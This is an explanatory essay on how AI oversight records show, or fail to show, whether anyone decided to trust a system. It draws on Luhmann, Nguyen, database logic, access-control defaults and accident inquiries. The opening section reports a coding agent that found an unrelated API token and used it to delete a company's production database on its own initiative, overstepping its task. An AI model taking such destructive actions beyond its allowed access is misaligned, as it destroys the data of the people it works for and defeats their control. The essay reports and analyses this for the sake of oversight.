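# Telling deliberate trust decisions apart from unexamined defaults in AI oversight records

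## What is the difference between deciding to trust a system and never having decided?

AI oversight means deciding what AI systems may do, monitoring what they do, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Much of this work depends on records, such as organisations' files on the systems they use, developers' published documents about their models, and the logs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other programs. A reader can usually tell from these records that people relied on a system. It is harder to tell whether anyone decided to, because reliance that someone considered and approved leaves much the same traces as reliance that no one thought about.

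On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. It hit a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. This required an API token, a string of characters that gives access to the provider's systems. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and deleted the volume in nine seconds.

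Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. "We had no idea", he writes, that it could also delete production data, and the company would never have stored it had it known. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. The provider's interface honoured the request as it would have honoured any authenticated command from a person or a script. The token reached everything in the account because "the path of least resistance" in creating one led there. (Railway later recovered the data.)

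Both men print the command, which contains a token, an instruction to delete and a volume identifier. The request's only information about permission was a valid token, and Railway's log of it, which neither man reproduces, could hardly contain more. If Crane had considered the danger a month earlier and decided that the agent should be able to delete production volumes, the line in the log would be the same.

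The closest thing to a written decision was a rule that restricted the agent by forbidding destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Crane says the rule is consistent with both Cursor's documented instructions and those of his own project. So somebody had thought about destructive actions and forbidden some of them, but the token still allowed the worst one.

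### Trust decisions and defaults

An identifiable person or body with authority makes a *trust decision* when they choose to rely on a system for a stated use and could have chosen not to. An *unexamined default* is reliance that continues because nobody with authority considered whether it should. An *adopted default* is a default setting that someone with authority considered and chose to keep.

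Crane had the authority to trust the token, and he did so for its stated use, domain changes. His decision didn't cover deletion, so if his account is right, the token's power to delete was an unexamined default. If he had read the permissions, seen that they covered the whole account and kept the token anyway, that power would have been an adopted default.

The two accounts disagree about whether there was another option. Crane writes that Railway's customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one that a user can restrict to a single project and environment. Nothing on his list limits a token to one kind of operation, such as domain changes, except perhaps a route meant for third-party apps. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because Crane could have kept the token off the disk either way, and he says he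 would have.

Two other choices in the incident are easy to confuse with a trust decision. Someone at Railway presumably chose how the token form worked, but Railway's designers had no authority to decide what PocketOS would risk. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote "I decided to do it on my own", but the agent's choice of a command is not a decision by PocketOS to rely on the agent.

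Large companies run into the same difficulty. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025. Amazon denied this and blamed a "misconfigured role", meaning a set of access rights that had been set incorrectly. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role "with broader permissions than expected". It is unclear from that phrase who expected narrower permissions. If an administrator had set the role up on purpose and the engineer misjudged it, someone had decided to grant that access, but if nobody had looked at the permissions, no one had made a decision. The public argument was about whether AI was at fault, and resolving it would not show which of these had happened.

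### Luhmann on trust and confidence

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, drew a similar distinction. He argues that people mostly live in what he calls confidence. They expect that cars will not suddenly leave the street and hit them, and they neglect the chance of disappointment because it is small and because they would not know what else to do. Trust requires the person to act, as when someone buys a used car or leaves a babysitter alone in the flat, though they could have gone without. The distinction depends on whether the person considered alternatives and chose one despite the possibility of disappointment, not on how likely disappointment was. Luhmann also counts a choice as trust only if the possible damage may be greater than the advantage, because otherwise the person could decide by ordinary calculation.

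People whose confidence fails look for the cause outside themselves, while people whose trust fails have to consider their own choice, and may regret it. Crane's post fits the first pattern closely. He blames Cursor and Railway, and all he says about his own token is what the company did not know. There is no particular reason to doubt him, but people who weighed a risk and lost also have a motive to describe it this way afterwards, so an account written after a failure is weak evidence of whether anyone weighed the risk.

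Luhmann writes that confidence can turn into trust once people can avoid the relationship or come to see that they can. Elections do this to political confidence to some extent, but the trust turns back into confidence when voters stop believing that their vote changes anything. He concedes that the classification is largely a matter of definition, since a visit to the doctor can be seen as unavoidable confidence in medicine or as a risky choice. If later readers can honestly describe the same reliance either way, a record has to include the alternatives that were open at the time, and an entry that only says "approved" is not enough. It also follows that when a new alternative appears, such as a narrower kind of token, everyone still holding the old kind has a choice about whether to keep it.

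Luhmann's test concerns what one person had in mind, but a trust decision needs more than that. An engineer who wonders for a minute how much access a token grants has considered alternatives in Luhmann's sense, yet the company has decided nothing. Some evidence also suggests that Luhmann makes trust too deliberate. In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Frederiksen interviewed people and found that trust and risk are different ways of managing uncertainty rather than parts of a single decision. His interviewees relied on familiarity and adaptation to contain risk so that they could keep trusting. The study concerns trust between people, so applying it to software is a guess. If it does apply, asking staff whether they trusted a system will reveal little about whether they ever decided to.

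### Nguyen on trust without questions

Luhmann does not count unexamined reliance as trust, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen does. *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes one of several forms of trust, which people can have in a rope or the ground as well as in other people. Trusting something in this sense means having an attitude of not questioning whether it will do its job. The attitude consists of a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform and a second disposition to deflect questions about the first.

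His main example is climbing. A beginner halfway up a wall already relies on the rope and may have excellent reasons to think it safe, but keeps worrying about it, and so does not yet trust it. One training method is to fall on purpose, many times, until falling becomes boring and the climber no longer thinks about the rope.

Such trust can start with a decision. Nguyen writes that deciding to trust a climbing rope is deciding to stop questioning it. Trust can also start without a decision, as when his toddler eats whatever he hands over. He warns against confusing what trust is with the basis on which someone came to trust. The climber who tested the rope and the child who never tested the food behave alike, so an observer who sees only their behaviour cannot tell which of them once had reasons. Likewise, the fact that an organisation has stopped checking an AI system's output is not evidence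 that it decided to trust the system, and only something written down at the time would be.

Nguyen also distinguishes doubting something in general from doubting it in a particular instance, which explains how a careful organisation can still have unexamined defaults. A memory researcher may spend her career asking whether human memory is reliable and never question her own recollection of breakfast. PocketOS seems to be a similar case. Crane had paid for what he considered the best model on the market and written safety rules into the project, so he had clearly thought about the risks of coding agents. But he had not considered the power of one stored token. Minutes of a board discussion on AI risk are therefore poor evidence that anyone decided on a particular use.

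Nguyen's account also applies to trust that began as a deliberate decision. The unquestioning attitude resists reconsideration, and breaking it takes stronger reasons than would ordinarily count against a belief. He compares it with memory, which preserves the full force of a past conclusion but often not the evidence for it. Organisations inherit decisions in the same way whenever staff move on. The successors keep the permission, but unless someone wrote down the evidence for it, they cannot tell whether it was a deliberate decision or a default.

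### Why some reliance has to go unexamined

None of this makes unexamined reliance a fault in itself. Luhmann holds that the alternative to confidence is permanent uncertainty, with nothing to replace the expectations one has given up. Anyone who takes part in an economy, for example, accepts money without deciding to. Luhmann's earlier book *Trust and Power* argues that without trust, anything would be possible at any moment, and nobody could endure that. Nguyen argues that limited beings have to economize on attention, closing some questions so they can work on others. *Hinge trust* (2025), which builds on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, describes a trust in people, objects and one's own senses that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs.

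The same regress appears in an office. An engineer checks what a token can do by reading the provider's documentation, and so relies on the documentation. If she checks the documentation by running a test, she relies on the test environment. The PocketOS agent went wrong at this point, since it guessed, according to text it later wrote, that its deletion would stay within staging. The engineer has to stop checking somewhere, so a rule requiring a decision behind every act of reliance would be impossible to follow and would probably produce many thoughtless approvals.

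As a rough guide, relying on a system deserves a deliberate decision when the organisation could avoid relying on it and the possible damage exceeds the benefit. These are Luhmann's conditions for trust, though he did not intend them for this purpose. A domain-editing key that can also destroy a company's data easily meets both conditions, while the arithmetic library underneath the booking software generally meets neither.

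### Three kinds of record and four kinds of case

In a *deployment record*, an organisation describes what it uses an AI system for, who is responsible for that use and what checks were made beforehand. Staff write it for managers, auditors and sometimes regulators before the system goes live, and should update it afterwards. A *model card* is a developer's short description of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A *system card* is usually longer and covers the model along with its safeguards and safety testing. Developers write both around the time of release for customers, researchers and the public. An *agent log* is a list of an agent's actions that software records automatically as the agent works. Engineers use it to trace faults, and investigators use it after incidents.

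Even if filled in perfectly, these documents could not all contain the same information. The developer's card can document the decision to release a model, but the developer doesn't know about a token on a customer's disk. The log starts when the permission already exists, so by default it records how the permission is used, not how it originated. Engineers are now working on that gap. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, held a session on tracing agents' delegated actions at its San Francisco meeting. She points out that standards groups have worked on delegation and accountability for decades. For now, the deployment record is the natural place for an organisation to document its own trust decisions.

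A *decision record* is an entry, made at the time of the decision, that states who decided what, on what evidence and for what scope. A *sign-off* is a recorded approval, which may or may not reflect a decision. People can also decide without writing anything down, so there are four possible cases. The examples are different imagined histories for the PocketOS token.

| | Someone with authority decided | Nobody with authority decided |
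|---|---|---|
| **The files contain an approval** | *Decided and recorded.* The founder notes that the agent may delete volumes, why he accepts the risk, and which volumes he means. | *Undecided but recorded as decided.* The founder ticks "approved" on a form listing forty permissions and reads none of them. |
| **The files contain no approval** | *Decided but unrecorded.* The founder weighs the risk on a phone call, accepts it, and writes nothing. | *Undecided and unrecorded.* Nobody knows that the token can delete anything. This is the history Crane gives. |

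A reader of the files can see which row a case belongs to but has to infer the column, which is what matters, from other evidence, as the investigators of the Ariane 501 rocket failure and the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod had to. A missing approval does not settle the column, and neither does a recorded one, because people who approve requests all day can do so out of habit. The grid applies to one use at a time, so the PocketOS token belongs in the left column for domain changes and in the right column for deletion.

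### What depends on the answer

Investigators need to distinguish a bad decision from a missing one, first of all because the two call for different repairs. After the incident, Railway made deletions through its interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its dashboard. That limits the damage whether or not anyone had decided to trust the system. Railway also promised to make the reach of each token more obvious at the moment of creation, which helps only people who had not noticed it. A founder who had knowingly picked the broadest token would pick it again. He would need better evidence about how agents behave, or somebody to argue with him.

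Responsibility also shifts, though it does not vanish. When someone decided to trust a system, others can ask whether that decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. Without a decision, they have to ask whose job it was to raise the question, and that person may never have worked with the system. Luhmann defines risk as future damage that people must regard as a consequence of their "own action or omission", so his definition can include a failure to raise the question. If organisations could avoid responsibility by saying that nobody had made a decision, they would have good reason to keep few records.

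The difference also matters before anything has gone wrong. A decision with a stated scope and evidence has conditions, and when they change, someone can notice that the decision no longer covers the case. Railway's interface ran every authenticated command immediately because deployment scripts depended on that, and Abdelwahab concedes that agents are stretching the assumptions behind this design. If PocketOS had kept a note that the token was for staff to edit domains, the arrival of an agent able to read the same disk would have been a reason to revisit the note. An unexamined default has no conditions whose change could prompt a review.

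## How can a record show that no decision was made?

People who never consider a question rarely record that fact. The evidence for an unexamined default is therefore usually a gap, such as an empty field in a register or old minutes that never mention the question. Logicians and database designers have studied since the 1970s what a reader may conclude from a gap. The answer depends mostly on how complete the records are.

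### Reading a gap as a "no"

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described the *closed-world assumption*, under which any fact that a database neither states nor implies counts as false. His example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry would leave open whether it does.

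The closed-world assumption greatly reduces the number of facts people have to enter. Reiter imagines a school database with four teachers, three students and four entries saying who teaches whom. If someone asks which teachers do not teach student B, the open-world answer is an empty list, because no entry states that anyone does not teach B. To get the natural answer, the school would have to enter all eight pairings that do not hold. The closed-world assumption supplies these automatically by adding "not *P*" for every elementary fact *P* that the database cannot prove. The system then answers questions from the enlarged set.

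This works only if the database has no gaps in what it covers. Reiter stresses that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain", and that a school unsure whether a teacher taught a student could not use it. He thought most applications met this condition. Airline schedules more or less meet it, since a flight that is not on the schedule does not run. AI registers generally don't, because staff can start using a system without telling whoever keeps the register, and a manager can approve one over the phone.

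The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose the minutes record that either the legal team or the security team approved a tool. Nothing in the file proves that the legal team approved it, so the assumption treats that as false, and the same goes for the security team. The file then implies that neither team approved the tool, which contradicts the minutes. Reiter proves that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose statements each have at most one positive conclusion, a condition that excludes entries like "either legal or security approved it".

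*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) studies a similar procedure, in which a program tries every possible proof of a statement and infers that the statement is false if they all fail. Clark showed that the procedure reaches only conclusions that follow from a "completed" database, in which the listed ways of establishing a fact are the only ways. For example, a company might count a system as approved if the board minuted the approval or a manager signed a form. Completing the database changes that "if" to "only if". If managers also approve systems in conversation, the completed version is false, and failing to find minutes or a form does not show that nobody approved the system.

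### Crossing a railway without looking

Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, saw logic programming's inability to deal directly with incomplete information as an important limitation. They kept negation as failure and added a second kind, which they called classical negation and many later writers call *strong negation*. According to lecture slides from TU Dresden, "not *a*" holds when *a* is missing from the set of conclusions, while "¬*a*" holds only when ¬*a* is itself in the set. If neither *a* nor ¬*a* is there, the answer is unknown.

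A standard illustration is a driver at a railway crossing, who could follow either of these rules:

```
cross ← not train     (nothing shows that a train is coming)
cross ← ¬train        (something shows that no train is coming)
```

A driver who has not looked, or whose view is blocked by a building, satisfies the rule with "not", but only one who has checked the line satisfies the rule with "¬".

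Negation as failure can be a careful choice. A court uses it deliberately when it presumes people innocent until they are proved guilty, because wrongly convicting someone is worse than wrongly acquitting them. Presuming guilt until innocence is proved would follow a rule of the same form, with terrible results. So whoever writes such a rule has to decide which error is more tolerable when information is missing.

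The corresponding rules for trust are:

```
trusted(x) ← not objected(x)     (trusted if not objected to)
trusted(x) ← approved(x)         (trusted if approved)
```

A system that nobody in authority has heard of counts as trusted if the rule is "trusted if not objected to", but not if the rule is "trusted if approved". On Crane's account, the PocketOS token's power to delete volumes would also have counted as trusted under the first rule, because nobody who knew of that power was in a position to object to it.

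Strong negation allows another rule, `trusted(x) ← ¬objected(x)`, which requires an entry recording that someone with authority looked for objections and had none. This is a reasonable description of an adopted default. An organisation that counts only formal approvals will miss these cases and underestimate how much its managers have decided.

"Nobody decided" is a negative statement, so the same two kinds of negation apply to it. An auditor can infer it from the absence of a decision in the register, but only after establishing that decisions are reliably recorded there. To establish this, the auditor needs a *coverage record*, an independent record for checking whether the register is complete. Alternatively, someone can investigate and enter a positive finding that no decision was made. Without either of these, a reader who finds a blank can't tell whether anyone made a decision.

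### Recording why an entry is missing

A *typed absence* is an entry that says why a value is missing. Ordinary databases use the same marker, null, whatever the reason. Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model that most of them use, proposed two markers instead, one for a value that exists but is missing and one for a value that could not apply.

Health care has gone much further, because a blank in a patient's record can be dangerous. A missing allergy entry might mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019), from the standards body behind the FHIR format for exchanging health records, lists fifteen codes for why data is missing. Several of them also suit a register field such as "Who decided to rely on this system?"

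| FHIR code | Meaning in a health record | Equivalent in an AI register |
|---|---|---|
| `not-asked` | The workflow did not lead to the value being known | Nobody put the question to a person with authority |
| `asked-unknown` | The source was asked and does not know | The system's owner cannot tell whether anyone decided |
| `temp-unknown` | The value may become known later | A review is under way |
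| `asked-declined` | The source declined to answer | The owner refuses to say |
| `masked` | Security, privacy or a similar reason prevents disclosure | A decision may exist, but this reader cannot see it |
| `not-applicable` | No proper value exists | Nobody uses the system |
| `unsupported` | The source system could not handle the element | The entry came from an older register without this field |

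Only `not-asked` points, indirectly, to an unexamined default. HL7's definition describes only the workflow, so a manager may have considered the question privately even though no procedure raised it. In the `temp-unknown` row, the reliance is no longer wholly unexamined, because someone with authority knows about the question while a review is under way, but staff may go on using the system for months before anyone answers it.

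HL7 warns that using the `masked` code may itself breach security or confidentiality, presumably because it reveals that there is something to hide. A company that writes "withheld" beside a security tool has the same problem, and may prefer to leave the field blank. Blank fields in developers' model cards are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

### What software does when no rule applies

A gap in a register can sit there for years, but access-control software has to answer each request at once. Its designers have therefore had to specify what a gap does. XACML, a language for writing access rules, is one of the more thorough attempts. In the version that the standards body OASIS (2013) published, one component evaluates the rules and another guards the resource and acts on the result. An evaluation has four possible outcomes:

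- *Permit*: the rules allow the request.
- *Deny*: the rules refuse it.
- *NotApplicable*: no rule covers the request.
- *Indeterminate*: an error or missing information prevented an answer.

If the result is NotApplicable or Indeterminate, the basic guarding component's behaviour is "undefined". An organisation can instead choose a deny-biased component, which refuses a request unless the result is Permit, or a permit-biased one, which allows a request unless the result is Deny. A permit-biased component therefore allows a request even if nobody wrote a rule about it.

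The gap can also disappear earlier, when the software combines the results of several rules. *Deny-unless-permit* returns Permit if any rule returns Permit, and Deny otherwise. *Permit-unless-deny* returns Deny if any rule returns Deny, and Permit otherwise. OASIS describes both as particularly useful at the top level of a set of policies, because they always give a definite answer. But an investigator can't tell from that answer whether any rule applied. *Deny-overrides* is more informative. A Deny overrides every other result, but if no rule applied, the result stays NotApplicable.

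The standard can flag missing information, but only if a rule's author sets an option called MustBePresent to true. The default is false, so an author who never thinks about the option will not get the flag. For example, a rule might depend on the user's department, and a request might arrive without one. The lookup returns Indeterminate if the option is true; otherwise, the software treats the department as an empty collection and continues.

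Defaults of this kind are often permissive for commercial reasons. In the September 2024 draft of XACML's next version, OASIS explains that vendors want their products to work in as many settings as possible, so they ship them with "the maximum possible privilege" and leave customers with stricter needs to restrict them. Railway's broad tokens fit this pattern. If the pattern holds generally, unexamined defaults will tend to be permissive.

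### Explicit and implicit refusals

Amazon's policy language Cedar has a stricter default. According to its documentation, Cedar refuses every request when there are no policies. This is an *implicit deny*, while a refusal caused by a policy that forbids the action is an *explicit deny*. Cedar returns a list of the policies that determined its answer, so a reader can check whether one of them forbade the action. The list is empty for an implicit deny. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same default for AI agents on Amazon's cloud platform, where an agent can take an action only if a policy permits it.

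A missing attribute can work in the requester's favour. Cedar's documentation gives an example of a policy that does not match if the user lacks an attribute it tests. If a permit policy fails to match for this reason, the request will probably be refused. But if a forbid policy fails to match, the prohibition does not apply, and any other policy that permits the request will let it through.

Implicit and explicit refusals look the same to the user, but they behave differently when the rules change. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* describes a policy that allows actions whose names begin with "Get" or "List" and denies actions whose names end in "Report". A request to create a new policy matches neither statement, so it is refused implicitly, and an administrator can later allow it by adding a permission. Adding a permission to generate reports changes nothing,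 because the explicit denial still applies. An explicit refusal therefore still holds when someone unaware of it adds a broad permission that would override an implicit one.

Logs can preserve the difference between explicit and implicit denials. AWS's *How can I get data to assist in troubleshooting IAM permission access* explains that error messages for explicit denials contain "with an explicit deny", while those for implicit denials contain "because no" followed by the type of policy that would have had to allow the action. Dendron's *Troubleshooting IAM*, a page adapted from Amazon's guide, warns that some services don't use this format, and that when a service control policy blocks a request, the message can mention an explicit deny even if the denial was implicit. An AWS diagnostic tool checks the policies themselves and reports which kind of denial occurred, which is safer than relying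 on the message.

All of this separates kinds of refusal, but AI oversight mostly needs to separate kinds of permission. The problem is smaller in a system that refuses by default, because someone must write a policy before anyone gets access. (The exception at AWS is the account's root user, who has full access from the start.) Offices usually permit by default. Staff keep using a tool until someone tells them to stop, as with XACML's permit-biased guard, so a tool that nobody has considered is allowed without any written decision.

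### An inventory of 100 systems

A hypothetical company's register lists 100 AI systems. Managers approved 40, rejected 5, and reviewed 15 and decided to keep their default settings. The other 40 entries are blank. The number of systems the company "trusts" depends on the counting rule.

| Register entry | Systems | Counted under "not rejected" | Counted under "someone decided to rely on it" |
|---|---|---|---|
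| Approved | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Kept at the default after review | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Rejected | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **95** | **55** |

The company's register has decisions about only 60 of its 100 systems, and only 55 of those are decisions to rely on the system. A manager could truthfully tell the board that the company has no objection on file to 95 systems, but the board would probably think someone had looked at all 95.

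XACML's combining rules reproduce both totals. Permit-unless-deny allows 95 systems. Deny-unless-permit allows 55 if someone wrote a permit rule for each of the 15 reviewed defaults, and 40 otherwise. Even with those permit rules, the stricter rule also distorts the record, because it refuses 45 systems although managers rejected only five. Deny-overrides returns 55 permits, 5 denials and 40 NotApplicable results. Only this output shows how many systems nobody ruled on.

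The figure of 55 is a minimum because every blank was counted as no decision. A manager may have approved some of the systems with blank entries in a meeting without telling the register's keeper. Based on the register alone, the number of systems that someone decided to rely on could be from 55 to 95.

Typed absences, which record why an entry is blank, narrow that range. Suppose an auditor finds that of the 40 blanks, 22 are "not asked", 8 are "asked but unknown", 6 are "withheld" and 4 are "not applicable" because nobody uses the system any more. Only the 8 unknown and 6 withheld entries could still conceal a decision to rely on a system, so the range shrinks to between 55 and 69. The auditor can then ask someone to make a decision about the 22 systems, search old correspondence for the 8, and have a reader with clearance check the 6.

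### Codes that people enter without thinking

These counts depend on accurate entries, and people can fill in a typed entry without thought. An employee with 40 blanks to fill in before the weekend can choose "not applicable" for all of them. If a form's menu opens with "not asked" already selected, people who never read the question will leave it selected, and a code meant to expose unexamined defaults will itself be an unexamined default.

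The same doubt applies to the 15 reviewed defaults, since a manager may have clicked "keep" on each one without reading it. If none of those reviews was real, the number of systems that someone decided to rely on falls from 55 to 40, but the register stays the same.

Software can create the same false appearance even when no one is careless. Cedar's documentation warns against identifying users by names that a company may reuse. If a policy gives access to "jane" and Jane leaves, a new employee given that username automatically gets the same access. The system will show an explicit permission backed by a policy, although nobody decided that the new employee should have access.

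A typed entry is still better evidence than a blank because other records, such as emails, calendars or a document's edit history, might contradict a code like "kept at the default after review", while a blank is compatible with any history. But to check the entry, an investigator needs to know who did the review and when, and the code alone doesn't record either.

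## What did accident investigators find when they looked for the decision?

Accident investigators can check an entry in ways that few auditors can. They compare the files with the machine, question the people who signed, and read minutes that were not meant for outsiders. Investigators did this for a European rocket, a British reconnaissance aircraft, two American space shuttles and a self-driving test car. They seldom found only a deliberate decision or only an unexamined default. Usually somebody had made a deliberate decision that rested on something nobody had considered.

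### Ariane 501: four variables protected, three not

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movements. The project had taken this system and its software from Ariane 4 almost unchanged.

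One routine in the software aligned the unit before launch. It calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it from 64-bit floating point to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error, and it did. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

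Engineers had considered this kind of error. The Board heard that they did not protect every conversion because they had set a limit of 80% on the computer's workload. They analysed each operation that could fail, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal velocity, because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The project partners made this decision jointly, at several contractual levels. They had the authority and the ability to add the protection, so leaving it out was a trust decision, although it was the wrong one for horizontal velocity.

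The source code protected four variables but included no reason for leaving the other three unprotected. A reviewer who knew only the code could not have told whether anyone had considered those three. The Board wrote that the assumption, "although agreed, was essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review", and attributed this to the amount of documentation. Yet the Board also praised the programme for the completeness and traceability of its documents. Even complete records are little help to reviewers if the reason for a choice is recorded far from the material they are reading.

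The reasoning about safety margins also depended on the rocket's trajectory. On Ariane 4, the variable could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. For Ariane 5, the partners agreed to leave the new trajectory data out of the unit's requirements and specification, so the omission was deliberate, but the Board gives no reason for it. The Board also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The omission also explains why nobody tested the unit under Ariane 5 flight conditions. The supplier could have done so by feeding it simulated acceleration signals on a turntable, and the Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure.

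A better-documented choice concerned the full-flight simulations. The project had planned to include the real units, then changed its mind in 1992 for four reasons:

- The units should already count as fully qualified from earlier tests.
- The electronics producing the test signals were not precise enough.
- Only a model could simulate the unit's failures.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6.

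The Board considered these arguments technically valid but still saw a "definite risk" in assuming that earlier tests or Ariane 4 flights had validated the unit for this rocket. The decision helped cause the loss, but because the reasons for it survived, the Board could answer them one by one.

Nothing comparable survived for the alignment routine itself, which served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. More than ten years earlier, designers had asked for it to keep running so that they could restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Launch teams used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". Even with the project teams' full cooperation, the Board could only say that this was "presumably" because people thought it unwise to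 change software that worked. Keeping the routine may have been an adopted default, but the assumption that it was safe in flight was an unexamined one, since the reviewers never realised what the routine might do after lift-off.

The Board also found that many of these choices followed a rule that software counts as correct until someone shows it to be at fault. It favoured the opposite rule, that software counts as faulty until the best current methods demonstrate that it is correct. The project's rule amounts to "trusted if not objected to", and the Board's to "trusted if approved". The alignment routine passed under the project's rule because nobody had found a fault in it, although nobody had looked for one on the new trajectory.

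To make the reversed rule workable, the Board wanted engineers to identify critical software in detail, list every implicit assumption in the code, and give justification documents as much attention as the code. It also wanted reviewers from outside the project to consider "the substance of arguments" rather than check that somebody had done the verifications.

### Nimrod XV230: signing off on open hazards

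On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air and then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The original duct dated from about 1969. Designers extended the hot-air system about ten years later and added permanent refuelling equipment about ten years after that.

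Unlike the Ariane partners, the people responsible for the Nimrod had a procedure that required them to address the question directly. From September 2002, regulations required military aircraft to have a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case from 2001 to about 2004. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

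According to the Review's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fatal one, was both. These labels were a fairly honest record of the gaps and their type, because anyone who read the hazard list would have learned that the assessment was unfinished. But the Review found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was still open. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

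The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable", so an honest gap became a confident and false answer. Whether this rating was a decision is debatable. The team had the authority to make one, and somebody chose the category. The Review says the team rated the outstanding risks on a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis" and had "outsourced its thinking", which suggests people filling in a form more than people weighing a fire. The best evidence comes from comparing the safety case with the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the UK regulator for military flying, goes through the errors:

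| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression protected the area | The area had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some was in poor condition |
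| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988, and about one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

A mistake can follow a real analysis, as the Ariane engineers' did, so it does not prove that nobody thought. The two mistakes here are different, because a technician could have checked the first by looking, and a crew member could have corrected the second in a sentence. Anyone who had seriously asked whether the duct could ignite fuel would have found out whether it was hot in flight. Haddon-Cave found that no one at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped draw up the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

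So the sign-off belongs in the grid's cell for things undecided but recorded as decided. According to the Review, this happened because everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. In the regulator's words, they were documenting "something which they already knew". Nguyen's climber, who has stopped thinking about the rope, would fill in a form about it in much the same way. The 30-year record was real evidence, but it applied less and less well because the refuelling equipment was newer than the aircraft, the fleet was ageing, and the RAF had been flying it harder since the late 1990s.

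Pressure on the people in charge made scrutiny even less likely. The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a defence logistics organisation with a target to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. The project team's leader told the inquiry that there was at times a "lack of supervision" from above. Haddon-Cave accepts that cuts and reorganisation distracted the team's senior officers from the safety case, but he does not excuse the officers.

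The pattern also appears outside large defence contracts. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod file with the food-safety plan of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of illness. The plan included physically impossible claims about cooling meat. It also did not consider how the butcher processed bought-in products, and mishandling these caused the outbreak. The inspectors missed both problems.

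### Challenger and Columbia: accepting the same risk again

The Nimrod safety case went through one main handover, but NASA had to clear the space shuttle for every flight, and it repeatedly did so despite known defects. Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, when a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing during launch. Each accident killed seven people.

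The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the Columbia and Challenger accidents. It recalled that the Challenger inquiry began by asking why NASA kept flying for years with known erosion of the O-rings, the rubber rings in the seals, and why managers decided on the eve of the launch that such cold weather was an acceptable risk despite their engineers' concerns.

The launch in the cold was plainly a trust decision, even though it was a bad one made under pressure. Engineers had objected, and managers could have waited but chose to launch. The years of flying with eroded seals are harder to classify, because people at NASA knew about the erosion but may never have decided to rely on the seals despite it.

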